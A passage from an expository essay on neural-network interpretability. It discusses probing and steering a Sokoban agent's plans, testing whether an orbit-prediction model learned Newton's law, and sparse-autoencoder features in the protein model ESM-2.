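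Bush and colleagues proposed two concepts that apply to each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, if ever. Both concern the future, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting where things are now. Linear probes trained on the agent's activations did considerably better than probes trained on the raw board.

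They then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, and added the probes' directions to the activations for particular squares, as if the agent already intended to take the longer route. It usually took that route. They did the same for the routes it pushed boxes along. They also saw plans form in the activations, extending forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changing when a route turned out to be blocked.

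The coarse attribution, "the agent plans", predicts that extra time will help, because an agent that merely reacted to the board would gain little from waiting. It doesn't predict which route the agent will take, or what will happen if someone alters a particular activation. The two concepts for squares predict both. In this case, the more exact attribution clearly predicts more, and its predictions held in experiments that could have refuted them.

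Even the exact version doesn't settle whether a state that shows where the agent will go is an intention or a forecast of the agent's own behaviour that other parts of the network then act on. Changing the state would alter the route in either case. To tell which it is, researchers would need a situation where an intention and a forecast would differ, such as one where something keeps pushing the agent off its chosen route. If the state is a forecast, it should come to include the pushes, which an intention wouldn't have to do.

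### Orbits without Newton's law

Good predictions can also lead researchers to attribute too much. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where planets in new systems would go next. An observer might say that it had learned how planets move, or that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation:

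*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The two attributions predict the same thing about orbits. They differ over what the network should do with a new problem that also depends on gravity.

Vafa and colleagues built their measure, which they call an inductive bias probe, on this difference. Any learner has to go beyond the examples it has seen, and its inductive bias is its tendency to do so in one way and not another. To test whether a network has learned a certain model of the world, they proceed as follows:

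1. State the model to be tested as a rule that assigns a state to every input. For planets, the state includes their positions, velocities and masses.
2. Create many small sets of examples in which the right answer depends only on that state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network briefly on each set.
4. Give the copies new inputs and check whether their answers depend on the state.

If the network has organised its knowledge around those states, it should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state. It should often give different answers to inputs with different states, since the small tasks assign those inputs unrelated answers. Testing this requires measuring both kinds of pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies of a network give both inputs the same answer in 98% of pairs that share a state. If they also do so in 95% of pairs with different states, they are hardly distinguishing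 the states.

When Vafa and colleagues trained the orbit network further to predict the forces on planets, its predictions on new cases were poor. They then used a program to search for a simple formula that fit the predicted forces. The formulas it found did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed between samples of solar systems. They conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb specific to the task.

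The history of astronomy makes this less surprising. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and Kepler's laws alone are not enough to calculate the force on a falling apple. The orbit network resembles someone who has good rules for orbits but cannot apply them to anything else.

The measure tests what the network reuses when it learns something new, which may differ from what it uses to predict orbits. The network might compute something like gravity inside one of its layers without the further training ever drawing on it. Vafa and colleagues' result does not exclude this, and intervening on the network's activations would be a more direct test. But the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims that the network has learned Newton's law, because that claim implied it would succeed at predicting forces, and it failed.

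The coarser attribution, "it has learned how planets move", remains true if it means only that the network can continue an orbit, but readers may take it as the stronger claim. A researcher can prevent this by saying which new tasks the attribution covers. In the same study, networks trained on Othello tended to group boards by their legal next moves, so a researcher who claims that such a network represents the board also needs to say for which tasks.

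### Features of a protein model

In biology, researchers can compare what they find in a network with databases of known categories. Elana Simon and James Zou did this in *InterPLM* (preprint 2024, journal 2025) for ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Its input is a string of letters such as MKTAYIA, one for each amino acid, and contains no human language.

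Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2's layers and compared the resulting directions with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what particular stretches of a protein do. They found up to 2,548 directions in a single layer that matched known categories. The matches covered up to 143 categories, including binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. When they examined individual units instead, at most 46 matched, covering 15 categories.

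Such a match can predict what an incomplete database leaves out. One direction was active on a short pattern called a Nudix box, which is found in a family of enzymes. It was also active on a protein whose Swiss-Prot record did not mention a Nudix box. Another database did list one there, so the attribution had correctly predicted a pattern missing from the record the researchers were using to test it.

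They also intervened on a direction for a pattern found in some proteins, such as collagen, where the amino acid glycine appears at regular intervals. Strengthening the direction at one position raised the probability that ESM-2 gave to glycine at later positions that fitted the pattern. We would not predict this spacing if we took the direction to mean only "glycine here".

Because there are far more matching directions than categories, several directions must share a label. Two "binding site" directions might respond to different kinds of site, or to different parts of the same one. The database category is only the nearest one that biologists have already named, so a more exact label should predict more about which proteins activate these directions.

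Many other directions matched no category. Some seemed to respond to coherent groups of proteins, and Simon and Zou had a language model describe what those proteins had in common. Such a description passes part of the test if it predicts which new proteins will activate the direction. But that would not show that the direction is used by ESM-2 or corresponds to anything in biology, and a direction found in one run of an autoencoder may not reappear in the next. A laboratory could learn more by altering the amino acids where the direction is most active and checking whether the protein stops working. If alterations elsewhere in the protein did less damage, and no known category explained the difference, biologists would have a reason to name the feature.
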